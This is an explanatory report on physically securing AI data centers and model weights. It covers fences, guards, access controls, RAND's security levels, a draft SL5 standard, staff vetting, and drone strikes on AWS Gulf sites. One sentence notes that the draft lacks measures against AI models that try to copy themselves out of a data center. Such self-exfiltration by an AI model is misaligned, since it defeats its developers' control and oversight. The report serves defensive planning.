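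Most fences will not stop a truck, so Google adds a crash barrier that can stop a fully loaded one, according to ServeTheHome's *The 6 Layers of Google GCP Data Center Security*, which is based on a Google video. Buyers can compare barriers by crash rating. Under the American standard ASTM F2656, an M30 barrier has stopped a 15,000-pound truck at 30 miles per hour in a test, and an M50 barrier has stopped one at 50. Because a vehicle's energy rises with the square of its speed, the M50 barrier has to absorb almost three times as much energy. A bend in the approach road slows vehicles, which can reduce the need for a stronger and more expensive barrier. Neither measure stops pedestrians or a vehicle that a guard has waved through.

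Guards at the gatehouse check vehicles and decide which to admit. At Google, a gate must close behind one vehicle before the next can enter, so a driver cannot follow another vehicle in. If a guard has to raise a barrier in an emergency, the approach to the gate must also be long enough to give the guard time to react. *Unified Facilities Criteria 4-022-01*, a US Defense Department manual on gate design, sets a minimum of three seconds for this reaction, or one second if somebody is standing by at the controls. A truck traveling at 30 miles per hour covers 132 feet in three seconds, before the barrier has started to move. Keeping the barrier up by default avoids this problem but slows every delivery.

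Guards at a gate can also become careless or do favors. AWS has supervisors watch both its officers and its visitors by camera.

### Lighting, cameras and sensors

Lighting helps guards and ordinary cameras at night and may deter people who fear being seen. It does not physically stop anyone, and it is useless if nobody is watching.

Thermal cameras form an image from heat, so they can pick out a person in complete darkness, but the image rarely captures a recognizable face or a license plate. Ordinary cameras can capture both if there is enough light. Google uses the two types together and overlaps the areas its thermal cameras cover, so that losing one camera does not leave a gap. Recordings also help investigators after an attack, as they did in San Francisco.

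Sensors raise an alarm so that staff do not have to spot every intruder on a screen. Some detect vibration in a fence, and others a person breaking a beam of light. Fortune (2015) reported on a talk in which Amazon described "trip-lights" between its perimeters. Wind, rain and animals can set off outdoor sensors, so CPNI recommends backing the sensors with cameras and lights that let the control room check what caused an alarm.

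Too many false alarms can defeat the whole system. On July 28, 2012, three anti-nuclear protesters got into the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee, which had three fences, each with its own sensors. FFT's *The Impact of Unreliable Security Systems on Emergency Response Times* (2025) reports that security staff had been routinely ignoring perimeter alarms. FFT sells security sensors, so it has an interest in blaming unreliable ones, but the case shows that a site can have most of the equipment in Google's second layer and still let intruders through.

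Manufacturers are trying to reduce false alarms by combining several kinds of sensor, a theme of an industry conference covered in *The Perimeter Has Evolved From a Line Into a System* (Rothman, 2026). An operator considering such a system should ask for its false-alarm rate at a comparable site over at least one winter.

### The control room, guards and robots

Alarms and camera feeds go to the control room. When a door alarm goes off at a Microsoft data center, the system automatically displays live video of the area, and a supervisor uses the cameras to guide whoever responds. The security team then investigates the cause and writes a report. AWS has security centers around the world that support its on-site teams. A remote center can keep watch if the local control room fails, but it cannot send its own staff to the fence.

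Guards can do things that equipment cannot, such as talk to a stranger, judge whether an open gate is suspicious and physically intervene. But foot patrols are a poor way to detect intruders on a large campus. A square site of 1,000 acres has a perimeter of five miles, which takes a guard about an hour and 40 minutes to walk. An intruder has plenty of time to cross the fence between patrols, so on a site that size it makes sense to leave detection mostly to sensors and keep guards ready to respond.

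Guards are also expensive. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four full-time guards, and about five once the operator allows for leave and training. Michael Subhan of the robot maker Ghost Robotics, quoted in eWeek's *Meet the $300K Robot Dogs Guarding Massive Data Centers*, puts the cost of a guard at about $150,000 a year. At that price, the post would cost $630,000 to $750,000 a year. Subhan's estimate is well above most American guards' wages, and his company sells an alternative, so an operator's own contract rate would give a better estimate. The operator also needs enough people for a long incident, and the British guidance *Data centre security* asks owners to show that they could sustain a response.

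Some operators have added four-legged patrol robots, often called robot dogs. Angelo (2026) reports in *Robot dogs priced at $300,000 a piece are now guarding* that Boston Dynamics' Spot costs $175,000 to $300,000. Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 starts at $165,000, according to Small (2026) in *Data Centers Are Deploying $175,000 Robot Dogs for Security*. Boston Dynamics estimates that Spot pays for itself within two years. Based on Subhan's figure for the cost of a guard, the most expensive Spot would do so only if it completely replaced one guard and cost nothing to run.

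People still have to maintain the robots and watch their video. The security company Asylon adapts Spot into a patrol robot called DroneDog and runs 300 to 350 patrols a day from a center near Philadelphia. ASIS International's *Lessons Learned from Letting the DroneDogs Out* describes an incident in December 2023, when a robot patrolling a utility yard in California came across a woman with bolt cutters who had cut through the fence. She threw rocks at the robot, tried to push it over and headed for some spools of copper cable. Meanwhile, Asylon's remote operator alerted the guards on site, and she fled without the copper.

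Asylon's chief operating officer estimated that this saved the client $10,000 to $20,000. A robot costing $175,000 would have to prevent roughly nine to eighteen such thefts to pay for itself, so its other uses may matter more. Robots can look for leaks and read gauges on their rounds, and they can cover hours when an operator has no guards. One of Asylon's customers could afford to staff only 75 percent of the guard hours it needed.

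Google, Amazon and Microsoft do not publish the cost of their fences, barriers and cameras. Costs vary with the terrain, the length of the boundary and the crash rating of the barriers, so quotes for the site are a better guide than any average.

### Whether the guards arrive in time

Detection, delay and response only work in combination. Guards arrive in time if they can check the first alarm and get to the target before the intruder reaches it. Barriers that slow the intruder before that alarm give the guards no extra time.

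Suppose a site's guards take 180 seconds to respond to an alarm. If a sensor on the outer fence detects an intruder who needs another 240 seconds to get through the remaining barriers, the guards arrive with 60 seconds to spare. If that sensor is broken and the first alarm comes from a door, when the intruder needs only 90 more seconds, the guards arrive 90 seconds too late.

A taller fence would not help with the broken sensor, since the intruder would climb it before being detected. The operator would have to repair the sensor, strengthen the barriers beyond the door or station guards closer. The 60-second margin is also easy to lose. If someone in the control room spends an extra 75 seconds working out whether a deer set off the alarm, *R* rises to 255 seconds and the guards again arrive too late.

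Even a working sensor misses some intruders. If the fence sensor detects 90 percent of them, guards can arrive in time for at most 90 percent of intrusions. A second sensor just inside the fence with the same detection rate would raise that limit to 99 percent if the two fail independently, because only 10 percent of the remaining 10 percent would get past both. Fog can obscure the view of two cameras at once, so a camera and a vibration sensor make a better pair.

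Unified Facilities Criteria's *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), a Defense Department manual on electronic security, gives an example with longer delays.

| Step | Delay in the example |
|---|---|
| Climb the fence | 8 to 10 seconds |
| Cross open ground | 1 second for every 10 feet |
| Get through an outer door, window or wall | 1 to 2 minutes |
| Get through a hardened inner door | 2 to 4 minutes |
| Work inside the room | 3 minutes |
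| Total | 8 minutes 39 seconds |

At the midpoint of each range, the total implies about 600 feet of open ground, which takes a minute to cross. That open ground delays the intruder more than six times as long as the fence does. An alarm at the fence gives guards about eight and a half minutes, while one that sounds only after the outer door is breached gives them six.

These times are illustrative, and the 2006 edition of the manual tells designers to get actual response times from the site's security officer. A rural campus that depends on the county police should find out how long they take to arrive by day and at night. The department published a newer edition, *Electronic Security Systems*, in 2025.

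The operator Compass Datacenters writes in *Taking a proactive approach to data center physical security* that motion-activated cameras can trigger a response in less time than an intruder needs to get through the fence. That is plausible, but guards still need time to arrive, and marketing can blur the difference between starting a response and completing one.

### Who sets the requirements

American owners mostly set their own security requirements, so protection depends heavily on what they and their tenants write into contracts. A contract that only lists a fence, cameras and guards leaves out how they work together. NPSA advises customers to ask which types of threat the operator designed its defenses against. They could also ask for a maximum response time and the results of drills.

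Contracts often refer to voluntary standards. TIA-942, from the American Telecommunications Industry Association, rates data centers from 1 to 4 on their buildings, power, cooling and telecommunications, and includes physical security in the building rating. The international series ISO/IEC 22237 has a part on security systems and assigns different areas of a site to protection classes. Both give buyers a common vocabulary. But a high rating for staying online through equipment failures is little indication of how quickly guards will reach the fence, so buyers have to check exactly what a certificate covers.

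The federal government has played a limited role. Bloomberg Government reported in April 2026 that a partial government shutdown had halted a planned study by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) of how data center failures might spread to sectors such as healthcare. The head of an industry group that shares threat information said CISA had been largely silent since then. But the FBI had increased its contact with operators, and the group's data center members were talking regularly to its field office in Northern Virginia. This contact helps operators learn about threats but does not require them to build anything.

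Britain made data centers part of its critical national infrastructure in September 2024, according to *Data centres*, a briefing for members of Parliament by Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026). That status does not prescribe fences or a number of guards. In *What Are The Physical Security Standards For Data Centres?*, the security contractor ProFM Group says no specific law governs their physical security, so it follows the NPSA and NCSC guidance. When the agencies first issued that guidance, Data Center Dynamics judged that experienced operators would find it too general to be very useful. It is probably more helpful to customers who do not know what to ask. The government was still amending a bill on new cybersecurity rules in October 2026, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

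Singapore passed a law in October 2026 that sets security, resilience and energy-efficiency requirements for major data centers. About two-thirds of the country's 70 data centers will need a license. Lee (2026), in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*, reports that the regulator can fine a company up to 1 million Singapore dollars or 10 percent of its turnover in Singapore. Under the same law, operators may also face action if they fail to deliver the economic benefits they promised.

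### Living next to the perimeter

Leases and security standards are meant to protect the servers, so they may not protect neighbors from glare or surveillance. Those protections depend on the operator's choices and on local permits, and they are much easier to settle before construction.

Lighting a site all night, as Microsoft does, can disturb people who live nearby. Shielded lamps that point downward reduce the glare, and thermal cameras let operators leave parts of the boundary dark. Gates and doors still need light, because guards have to recognize faces and read license plates there.

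Landscaping can improve both a site's security and its appearance. A bank of earth hides the building from the road and can block vehicles. Trees and shrubs make a fence look less harsh, but if they are too close to it, they give intruders cover and obstruct cameras. Sites usually keep a clear strip along the fence and plant farther out. A deep setback puts more distance between homes and the machinery but uses more of the land that some residents want to save.

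A camera on a tall pole may overlook bedrooms and gardens. Microsoft keeps its recordings for at least 90 days unless local law requires otherwise, and a neighbor could reasonably object to a company keeping footage of their garden for that long. The operator can angle cameras along the fence and use privacy masking, software that blacks out chosen parts of the picture. It can also invite neighbors to see the masked view, which is more convincing than a written assurance and reveals little about the site.

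Guards need clear instructions for dealing with people on public land. NPSA warns that attackers often study a site beforehand, so guards have reason to watch for people doing that. But a resident photographing a noisy generator for a complaint to the county may look similar. In the United States, people may generally photograph whatever is visible from a public road, and a private guard there usually has no more authority than any other private citizen. A guard can greet the person, offer a contact number and note anything specific that seems wrong. Blocking the road, following the person home or demanding that they delete the pictures would give the resident reason to complain about intimidation as well as noise.

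Patrol robots may also alarm people. More than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada use Boston Dynamics' Spot robot, according to Bloomberg's *Boston Dynamic Robot Dogs Increasingly Used By Police Departments* (2025), which notes concerns about ethics, oversight and military-grade tools in civilian settings. The company's license forbids arming Spot, but someone watching it through a fence can't know that. Asylon advises clients to tell employees about a robot before it arrives, and often sets up a table in the cafeteria where they can ask questions, such as whether it has lasers. An operator could hold a similar session for the people across the road.

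## Controlling who enters the building and reaches the servers

A fence is meant to keep out people who have no business on the site, but technicians, cleaners, electricians and delivery drivers need to get in, and some of them work within arm's reach of the servers. Inside the building, an operator has to establish who each person is, decide what they need to reach and keep them out of everything else. These controls also have to work against insiders, who have valid badges.

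### One contractor's visit

Suppose a pump that cools a row of AI servers starts to leak, and the operator calls in a technician from the manufacturer. Several large operators publish their procedures for such visits. Any one site may not follow all of them, but together they cover every step from requesting access to leaving the building.

At AWS, an approved employee requests the visit on the technician's behalf, giving a business reason, the layer of the data center she needs to reach and a time limit. Microsoft also has visitors sign an NDA, and the site's managers review each visit in advance. Managers must also approve any maintenance equipment brought in, including her tools. It is worth insisting on a precise request, such as "replace pump 4 in hall B, Tuesday morning", because anyone can later compare it with what she did, whereas "maintenance" would cover almost anything.

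The request follows the principle of least privilege, which means giving each person only the access their job requires. This limits what a dishonest technician, or someone who stole a technician's badge, could do.

When a visitor arrives, a guard checks their government ID against the approved access request. Microsoft gives escorted visitors a sticky badge marked "Escort Only", which opens no doors and expires within 24 hours if not returned. A contractor who comes every week might instead get a badge that opens certain doors for an approved period.

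People with their own badges also pass a biometric check, in which a reader compares a physical feature such as a fingerprint or an iris with a stored record, so a stolen badge is not enough to get in. But biometric readers sometimes reject authorized people, and nobody can change their fingerprints after a data breach. The data center operator EdgeCore tells anyone the reader rejects to try once more and then call security, so someone has to be available to take the call.

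The next obstacle is an access control vestibule, a small space between two interlocking doors that admits one verified person at a time. Google uses a version called a circle lock at some of its inner layers. As Wong describes it, a person swipes a badge, steps into a tube-shaped doorway and has their eyes scanned before the far side opens. An escort and a visitor cannot go through together, so a site with circle locks needs another supervised way in for visitors.

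Vestibules exist mainly to prevent tailgating, in which an unauthorized person follows an authorized one through a door. EdgeCore distinguishes this from piggybacking, in which the authorized person knowingly lets the other in, often out of politeness. At an ordinary door, preventing piggybacking depends on employees being willing to shut the door on a colleague, which EdgeCore tells them to do whatever the colleague's job title. A vestibule spares employees this embarrassment, but it costs more than a door, takes up space and slows everyone down at shift changes, so operators tend to save vestibules for the most important entrances. People must still be able to get out in a fire, so AWS server-room doors can be opened as emergency exits, but doing so sets off an alarm.

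Microsoft screens the technician's whole body for metal before she enters the server room and again when she leaves. This matters because model weights can fit on a drive small enough to hide in a pocket. She may use her phone for emergency calls and notes, but she may not take photographs with it or plug it into anything. Cameras cover the front and back of every rack, and her escort and a supervisor in the control room watch her work. The escort should know enough about cooling systems to tell a normal repair from an unusual one.

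Entry controls could still fail, and Google plans for an attacker who already has permission to be in the server room. It removes or disables unneeded ports on its machines, encrypts stored data and, in some cases, locks racks inside enclosures with tamper alarms. Its systems detect combinations of signals, such as a rack door alarm and a sign that someone has opened a machine's case. They can then wipe sensitive data from the affected machines, cut the rack off from the network and move its work elsewhere. Requiring more than one signal makes a clumsy repair less likely to stop a long training run.

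If the technician had come to replace a storage drive, the checks would have continued after she left. Google tracks every drive by barcode from purchase to destruction. It overwrites the data on a failed drive with zeros, and if that does not work, it locks the drive away until staff can destroy it. AWS keeps all storage media in its data centers until staff have destroyed or securely erased it. At Microsoft, two employees supervise any media that goes outside the secure area. This two-person rule prevents anyone from carrying out a sensitive task alone. Companies can apply the same rule in software, for example by requiring two people to approve any copying of model weights.

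On her way out, the technician hands back her badge at a final checkpoint, and the system closes her access record. AWS server rooms require people to badge out as well as in, so the log records how long each person stayed. Some sites add anti-passback, which raises an alarm if a badge is used to enter an area twice without being used to leave in between.

Removing access is the step operators can most easily forget, because nothing stops working if they don't. AWS ends a person's access when the approved period runs out, even if that person still works for Amazon. Microsoft removes access immediately when someone leaves or changes jobs, and reviews the full list every quarter. With quarterly reviews alone, a contractor who finished the day after one review could keep a working badge for almost three months. Metal keys are even harder to take back. If one goes missing, Microsoft may have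 to change the lock on one rack or on every door in the facility, depending on the key.

### Shared badges and propped doors

Entry rules usually weaken gradually, as people find ways around whatever slows them down. The access logs often show this before anything goes missing.

| What the records show | Possible explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A badge enters twice without leaving | Two people share it, or its owner followed someone out | Check the video and speak to the owner |
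| One door stays open at the same time each day | Deliveries, breaks or a slow reader | Find out who needs the door, and why |
| A badge works but has no current job attached | Access outlasted the contract | Cancel it and look for others from the same firm |
| One employee is escorting six visitors | Too few escorts | Limit the number of visitors per escort |
| A busy door has had no alarms for months | The sensor may be broken | Test it |

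EdgeCore bans shared badges, propped doors and tailgating, and it can suspend offenders' access or remove them from a contract. Under its policy, convenience "shall never take precedence over established security requirements". The Security Industry Association, a trade group, puts more weight on convenience. Its *Data Center Security Principles* (2026) calls for "proportionate security friction", meaning no more inconvenience than the risk justifies. When two measures protect equally well for the same cost, it recommends the one that interferes less with work.

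These positions are compatible if the first applies to the people using a door and the second to whoever designs it. An employee who props open a door has broken a rule, but if dozens of people prop open the same door, the operator has probably put the reader or the door in the wrong place. Punishing them will mostly teach them to avoid being caught on camera.

Outside audits can catch some of these failures. Auditors check AWS against more than 2,600 requirements a year and may interview its staff, but people tend to behave well while an auditor is watching. A better test is to have an unfamiliar person, with management's permission, try to follow employees through a door on an ordinary day and count how many object.

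### Access during construction

The technician visits a finished building with a settled list of staff. During construction, thousands of workers from many subcontractors may pass through a site, some for only a few days. AI companies also want to use each hall as soon as it is ready. *Securing Data Centers* (Dunton, 2025), also from the Security Industry Association, reports that operators now switch on one building or hall while crews are still working on the next. Servers worth millions of dollars may then be on the other side of a temporary wall from people the operator has never vetted.

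The permanent security system may not be ready either. Dunton found data centers that went live before their perimeter systems worked. Other sites had cameras that were supposed to recognize faces but were mounted 18 feet up. Some owners discovered missing or wrongly installed parts only after the warranty had expired. One cause is that construction contractors usually handle fences and gates while security contractors handle cameras and badge readers, so nobody is responsible for making them work together. The association's members sell security equipment and services, which gives it a reason to emphasize such problems, but the faults are specific enough for an owner to check.

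Dunton recommends dividing a half-built campus into zones, with a clear boundary between live and construction areas, separate access for each and temporary cameras until the permanent ones work. An electrician wiring the third building would then have a badge that does not open the first. EdgeCore's badge rules apply on its construction sites as well as in its data centers, and badge holders must return their badges when a contract ends. For short-term crews, giving every badge an end date is safer than relying on a subcontractor to report who has left.

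Before a hall goes live, the operator should cancel the builders' badges for it, change any locks they had keys to and replace the default passwords on door controllers and cameras. It also needs to search the hall for devices that don't belong there, because one hidden behind a finished wall could stay in place for years. Dunton advises owners to accept equipment only once it has been shown to work, rather than as soon as it is installed.

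### RAND's five security levels

These procedures suit a site whose likely intruders are thieves, vandals and the occasional disgruntled employee. A foreign intelligence service can spend years on an operation, bribe or threaten staff, and tamper with equipment before it is delivered. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) proposed five security levels based on the attackers a system should be able to stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

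| Level | Attackers it should stop | Physical measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | The normal security of a cloud provider's data center |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Guards, entry only for authorized people, a visitor log |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Guards or locks at all times, regular sweeps for intruders and unauthorized devices |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | More guards, detailed logs of all access, no devices near the weights |
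| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Even more guards, supervision of everyone, rigorous device inspections |

As described, the controls on the technician's visit meet the physical requirements of SL2 and some of those for higher levels. But the levels apply to a whole system, including its software, staff and suppliers. RAND warns that strength in one area does not compensate for a gap in another; a circle lock, for example, does not protect a second copy of the weights on a laptop somewhere else.

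RAND based the levels on interviews with more than 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

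The experts also disagreed about how many people should be able to reach the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable. If each person with access independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of stealing the weights for a foreign state, whether for money or under threat, the chance of at least one theft would rise with the number of people who had access.

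| People with access | Chance that at least one is compromised | Chance that at least two are |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 percent | 0.04 percent |
| 1,000 | 63 percent | 26 percent |

If one person can take the weights alone, cutting access from 1,000 people to 30 reduces the annual risk from 63 percent to 3 percent. A two-person rule reduces it further, but it helps far more in the group of 30, where there are very unlikely to be two compromised people. The group of 1,000 is quite likely to include two, although they would still have to get themselves assigned to the same task. This reasoning also understates the risk by assuming that people are compromised independently, because a state that knows about the rule can set out to recruit two people.

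### The draft SL5 standard

RAND's report describes SL5 in outline. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025 that brings together security staff from AI labs, government specialists and data center companies, has produced a more detailed version. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft published in March as version 0.1, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware, so that labs could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 if they choose to. The measures are meant to protect against an attacker equivalent to 1,000 skilled people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

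The physical requirements draw on ICD 705, the US intelligence community's rules for rooms where people handle its most sensitive secrets. The draft divides a site into Red Zones and Black Zones. Any system with a network path to protected models or secrets must be in a Red Zone. A reception area in the same building could be a Black Zone if none of its systems has such a path.

The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form an enclosure with no gaps, even where pipes, cables and air ducts pass through. They also muffle sound so people outside cannot overhear conversations. Windows are banned unless a safety code requires them, in which case they must not open and must block radio signals and the view inside.

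Electronic equipment gives off faint electromagnetic signals as it works, and a well-equipped spy may be able to recover information from them. The US government calls protection against this TEMPEST. Under the draft, Red Zones need shielding against radio signals, separate conditioning of the power supply and wired connections for all equipment. Racks that process the most sensitive models also need their own shielded enclosures, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power, across a wide range of frequencies.

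Every entrance and exit has a vestibule with interlocking doors and sensors that detect a second person, and requires at least two forms of identification. Only staff with the highest of five internal clearance levels may enter without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. The cooling technician would need one of them to escort her throughout her visit. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five employees, so keeping two authorized people in a zone takes about ten, all with the highest clearance.

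Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if protected material is in "open storage", meaning accessible to anyone in the room. They have 15 minutes if it is in "closed storage", meaning locked in approved containers while the room is empty. These categories were designed for documents. Nobody can lock a running server in a safe, so a working data hall would presumably have to meet the 5-minute limit. A rural site that depends on the county police would probably miss that limit, so it would need its own response force.

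Better chips will not remove the need for these rooms soon. Confidential computing, which protects data inside a processor while it is in use, was one of the few measures that RAND's experts strongly agreed on. But Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial chipmakers do not design it to withstand physical attacks, so somebody still has to keep attackers away from the chips. Another proposal in the draft would create more work for guards. It would limit how much data can leave over a network from systems that hold model weights, and larger transfers would go on encrypted drives. Staff would then have to carry drives containing weights out of the building, which its checks are meant to prevent.

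The draft leaves several important questions open:

- whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help;
- whether a company's own security chief can credibly certify its Red Zones, as the draft proposes, when the government normally accredits such rooms;
- whether the systems that hold weights need a separate rack, room or building;
- how much shielding racks really need;
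- how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression that several Red Zones share;
- how to screen staff who are not US citizens or who work abroad.

It also contains no measures specifically for AI models that try to copy themselves out of a data center, although it counts such models as a kind of insider. These gaps make version 0.1 more useful for planning a building than for certifying one. An operator starting construction in 2027 could reasonably leave room for vestibules and shielding, which are hard to add afterward, and wait for a later version before settling the clearance rules.

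### What AI labs say they have adopted

In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had applied its ASL-3 security standard to Claude Opus 4. It cited more than 100 controls, including limits on how quickly data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights and a rule that two people must approve access to those weights. It said the measures were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, which makes the measures closer to RAND's SL3 than to SL4 or SL5. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had introduced fingerprint scans for some office areas, kept much of its technology on offline systems and tightened physical security at its data centers.

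Both accounts date from 2025 and focus on digital access and offices. They give little detail about the server rooms, partly because other companies often control entry to them. At Hawesville, for instance, Anthropic will depend partly on TeraWulf's vetting and badge rules.

Senior security staff from both labs contributed to the SL5 draft, but it lists them as individuals and does not treat their help as an endorsement. According to a profile of Thiergart by the research training program MATS, her team is building mock SL5 data centers in coordination with leading labs. This shows that the labs are interested, but not that a working SL5 site exists.

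Independent evidence is limited. In their 2026 study for RAND on protecting know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels. The word "might" suggests that even specialists who work closely with the labs cannot confirm this. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society what the field most needed. Ways to audit the security of AI companies ranked seventh in importance, so there is apparently no accepted method yet. Several of the authors disclose that they work for Irregular, a company that sells such audits.

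Most of these promises are also voluntary. According to the International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), 12 companies published or updated documents in 2025 describing how they would manage the risks of more capable models, but only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into law. A lab's statement is therefore good evidence of which attackers it has in mind, but much weaker evidence that its physical security would stop them. A customer or regulator could reasonably ask for recent results from an outside team that tried to get in, and for the number of people who can reach the weights.

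### What strict security costs the staff

Measures meant to catch the few spies among technicians and researchers burden all of them. In the SL5 draft, the burden increases with a person's access. Everyone fills in a long background form modeled on the US government's security clearance form, and repeats the screening every 13 to 18 months. People at the middle level must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those at the next level must also notify the company of their travel, and those at the top may face restrictions after they leave the company.

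Such rules affect foreign staff most, and American AI depends on foreign staff. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70 percent of the leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. In June 2026 the US government required a license before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, including its own foreign employees, until the government lifted the order on June 30. A ban on foreign staff would keep out some spies, but it would not stop citizens from selling secrets and could send valuable researchers to rival countries.

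Just Security favors vetting based on what a person can access and on their conduct, such as continuing ties to a foreign government, rather than on nationality alone. Most employees would get only basic checks, while the few who can move raw weights would face the closest scrutiny. This follows the same logic as least privilege and seems fairer than a ban based on nationality, but it is hard to do well. California, where most leading labs are headquartered, gives job candidates the right to a copy of certain background reports written by outside investigators. One expert told the US Senate that this can deter companies from checking for foreign influence, because they do not want to show a candidate a counterintelligence assessment. The right also lets candidates correct mistakes that could keep them from being hired. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 offers AI companies federal help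 with vetting, which could keep sensitive information inside the government, though a rejected candidate might then never learn why.

Monitoring employees can also lead a security team to mistake critics for threats. According to the federal guidance that the SL5 draft builds on, some insider crimes follow a pattern of disgruntled behavior and conflicts with colleagues, but using personnel records to look for such signs raises serious privacy concerns. An employee who complains about safety or objects to a military contract may look disgruntled. If colleagues see that person lose access, they may stop reporting problems, including propped doors and suspicious visitors. It is safer to base investigations on specific acts, such as copying files without a work reason, and to have lawyers review any use of personnel records.

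Strict rules also slow down research. Under the SL5 draft, staff cannot write and run code interactively on the systems that hold the weights, and every program needs testing and a digital signature before it runs. This would seriously hinder researchers who are used to trying an idea within minutes. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures like these, which affect productivity, collaboration and culture.

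Careful design can make access controls less burdensome. RAND recommends letting researchers work with a model through restricted software that makes the weights difficult to copy, so that far fewer people need direct access. The SL5 draft allows quick experiments on a wider network, away from the weights. Floor plans can help contractors too. If pumps, valves and electrical panels are in a corridor outside the Red Zone, a cooling technician can fix a leak there without a top-level escort or a shielded room. With liquid cooling, this is only partly possible, because the pipes run all the way to the chips.

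## Protecting power and cooling, and preparing for attack from the air

Much of the equipment that keeps a data hall running is outside it. Transformers at a substation lower the transmission line's voltage to a level the site can use. Chillers and cooling towers stand on roofs or in yards because they must release heat outdoors, and some use water from the town's supply. Fiber-optic cables run for miles under public roads before they reach the fence. Damage to any of these can stop the servers even if nobody breaks into the building.

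### Power, cooling, fiber and building controls

When the grid fails, batteries typically run the servers for a few minutes while the generators start. Cooling can fail sooner. Suppose the cooling loop of a 200-kilowatt rack holds 100 liters of water. If the chillers stop, the water warms by about half a degree Celsius every second, or 30 degrees in about a minute, and the rack has to shut down. A tank with another 1,000 liters per rack would extend that to more than eleven minutes, long enough for the generators to start and the chillers to recover.

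Building-control systems are the computers that run the pumps, chillers, valves and electrical breakers. Contractors often maintain them remotely, so an intruder who gained access to that connection might be able to turn off the cooling from another country. Operators can put these systems on a separate network, open the contractors' connection only for scheduled jobs, and train staff to run the pumps by hand.

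Large transformers are hard to replace because manufacturers build them to order and can take two years or more to deliver one. In 2013, gunfire damaged 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California. The utility rerouted power and avoided a major blackout, but repairs took almost a month. A data center that depends on one substation may have no other route for its power.

| Measure | What it does | What it costs or delays |
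|---|---|---|
| Substation on the operator's land | Puts the transformers behind the operator's fence and guards | Land, utility approval and the wait for transformers |
| Solid wall around the transformers | Blocks the view, and some gunfire, from the road | Space for airflow and repair crews; no cover from above |
| Spare transformer | Can cut replacement time from years to weeks | Often millions of dollars for a machine that may never run |
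| Second fiber route | Keeps the site connected if a digger cuts one cable | New trenches and permits, sometimes for miles |
| Generators and batteries | Carry the load through a blackout | Fuel, upkeep, air-quality permits and noise |
| Water tanks, or cooling that uses little water | Keep the site running if the water supply fails | Land, or higher electricity use |

A backup route has to be separate from the main one along its whole length. Cables from two telecom companies may cross a river on the same bridge, so an operator needs to see maps of the actual routes before paying for the second route.

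Backup power takes up a lot of space. A 100-megawatt building needs 34 generators of 3 megawatts each, plus a few spares. At roughly 14 kilowatt-hours per gallon of diesel, they would burn about 7,000 gallons an hour, or 340,000 gallons in two days. A one-gigawatt campus would need ten times as many generators and ten times as much fuel, so an operator may choose to back up only the cooling, the network and the machines that serve customers, and let training jobs stop. Generators also don't help if firefighters have to shut them off, as happened to Amazon in March 2026.

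### The drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers

AWS groups its data centers into regions and divides each region into at least three availability zones. According to the Associated Press report *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026), the zones in a region are physically separate but all within 60 miles of each other. A customer that runs its software in two zones should be able to keep operating if one zone fails.

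On March 1, 2026, early in the Iran war, drones hit AWS sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026) reproduces AWS's status updates from March 1 to 3. At about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time, late afternoon in the UAE, what AWS first called "objects" struck a data center and started a fire. Firefighters shut off power to the building and its generators, and AWS had to wait for permission to restore it. By the next morning, a second of the region's three zones had also lost power.

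About a day and a half after reporting the first fault, AWS confirmed that drones were the cause. They had struck two of its facilities in the UAE, and another had landed near a third, in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from firefighting caused further damage. AWS said it would have to repair both cooling and power systems.

AWS had designed its main storage service, S3, to survive the loss of one zone, and S3 kept working normally after the first strike. Once the second zone failed, customers had trouble storing and retrieving data. Machines already running in the third zone continued to work, but for a time customers could not start new ones anywhere in the region.

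The strikes disrupted banking, payments and ride-hailing across the Gulf for more than 24 hours, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Chan described the disruption as localized and limited. That is fair compared with the software faults that have taken AWS customers offline worldwide, but the disruption would still have been serious for any Gulf resident whose bank stopped working.

AWS's estimates of the recovery time grew much longer over the following months.

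| Date | What AWS told customers |
|---|---|
| March 1 | Recovery would take several hours |
| March 2 | Recovery would take at least a day, and later that day, that it would be "prolonged" |
| April 30 | Recovery would take several months |
| September 15 | AWS could not restore data held only in one UAE zone or only in Bahrain |

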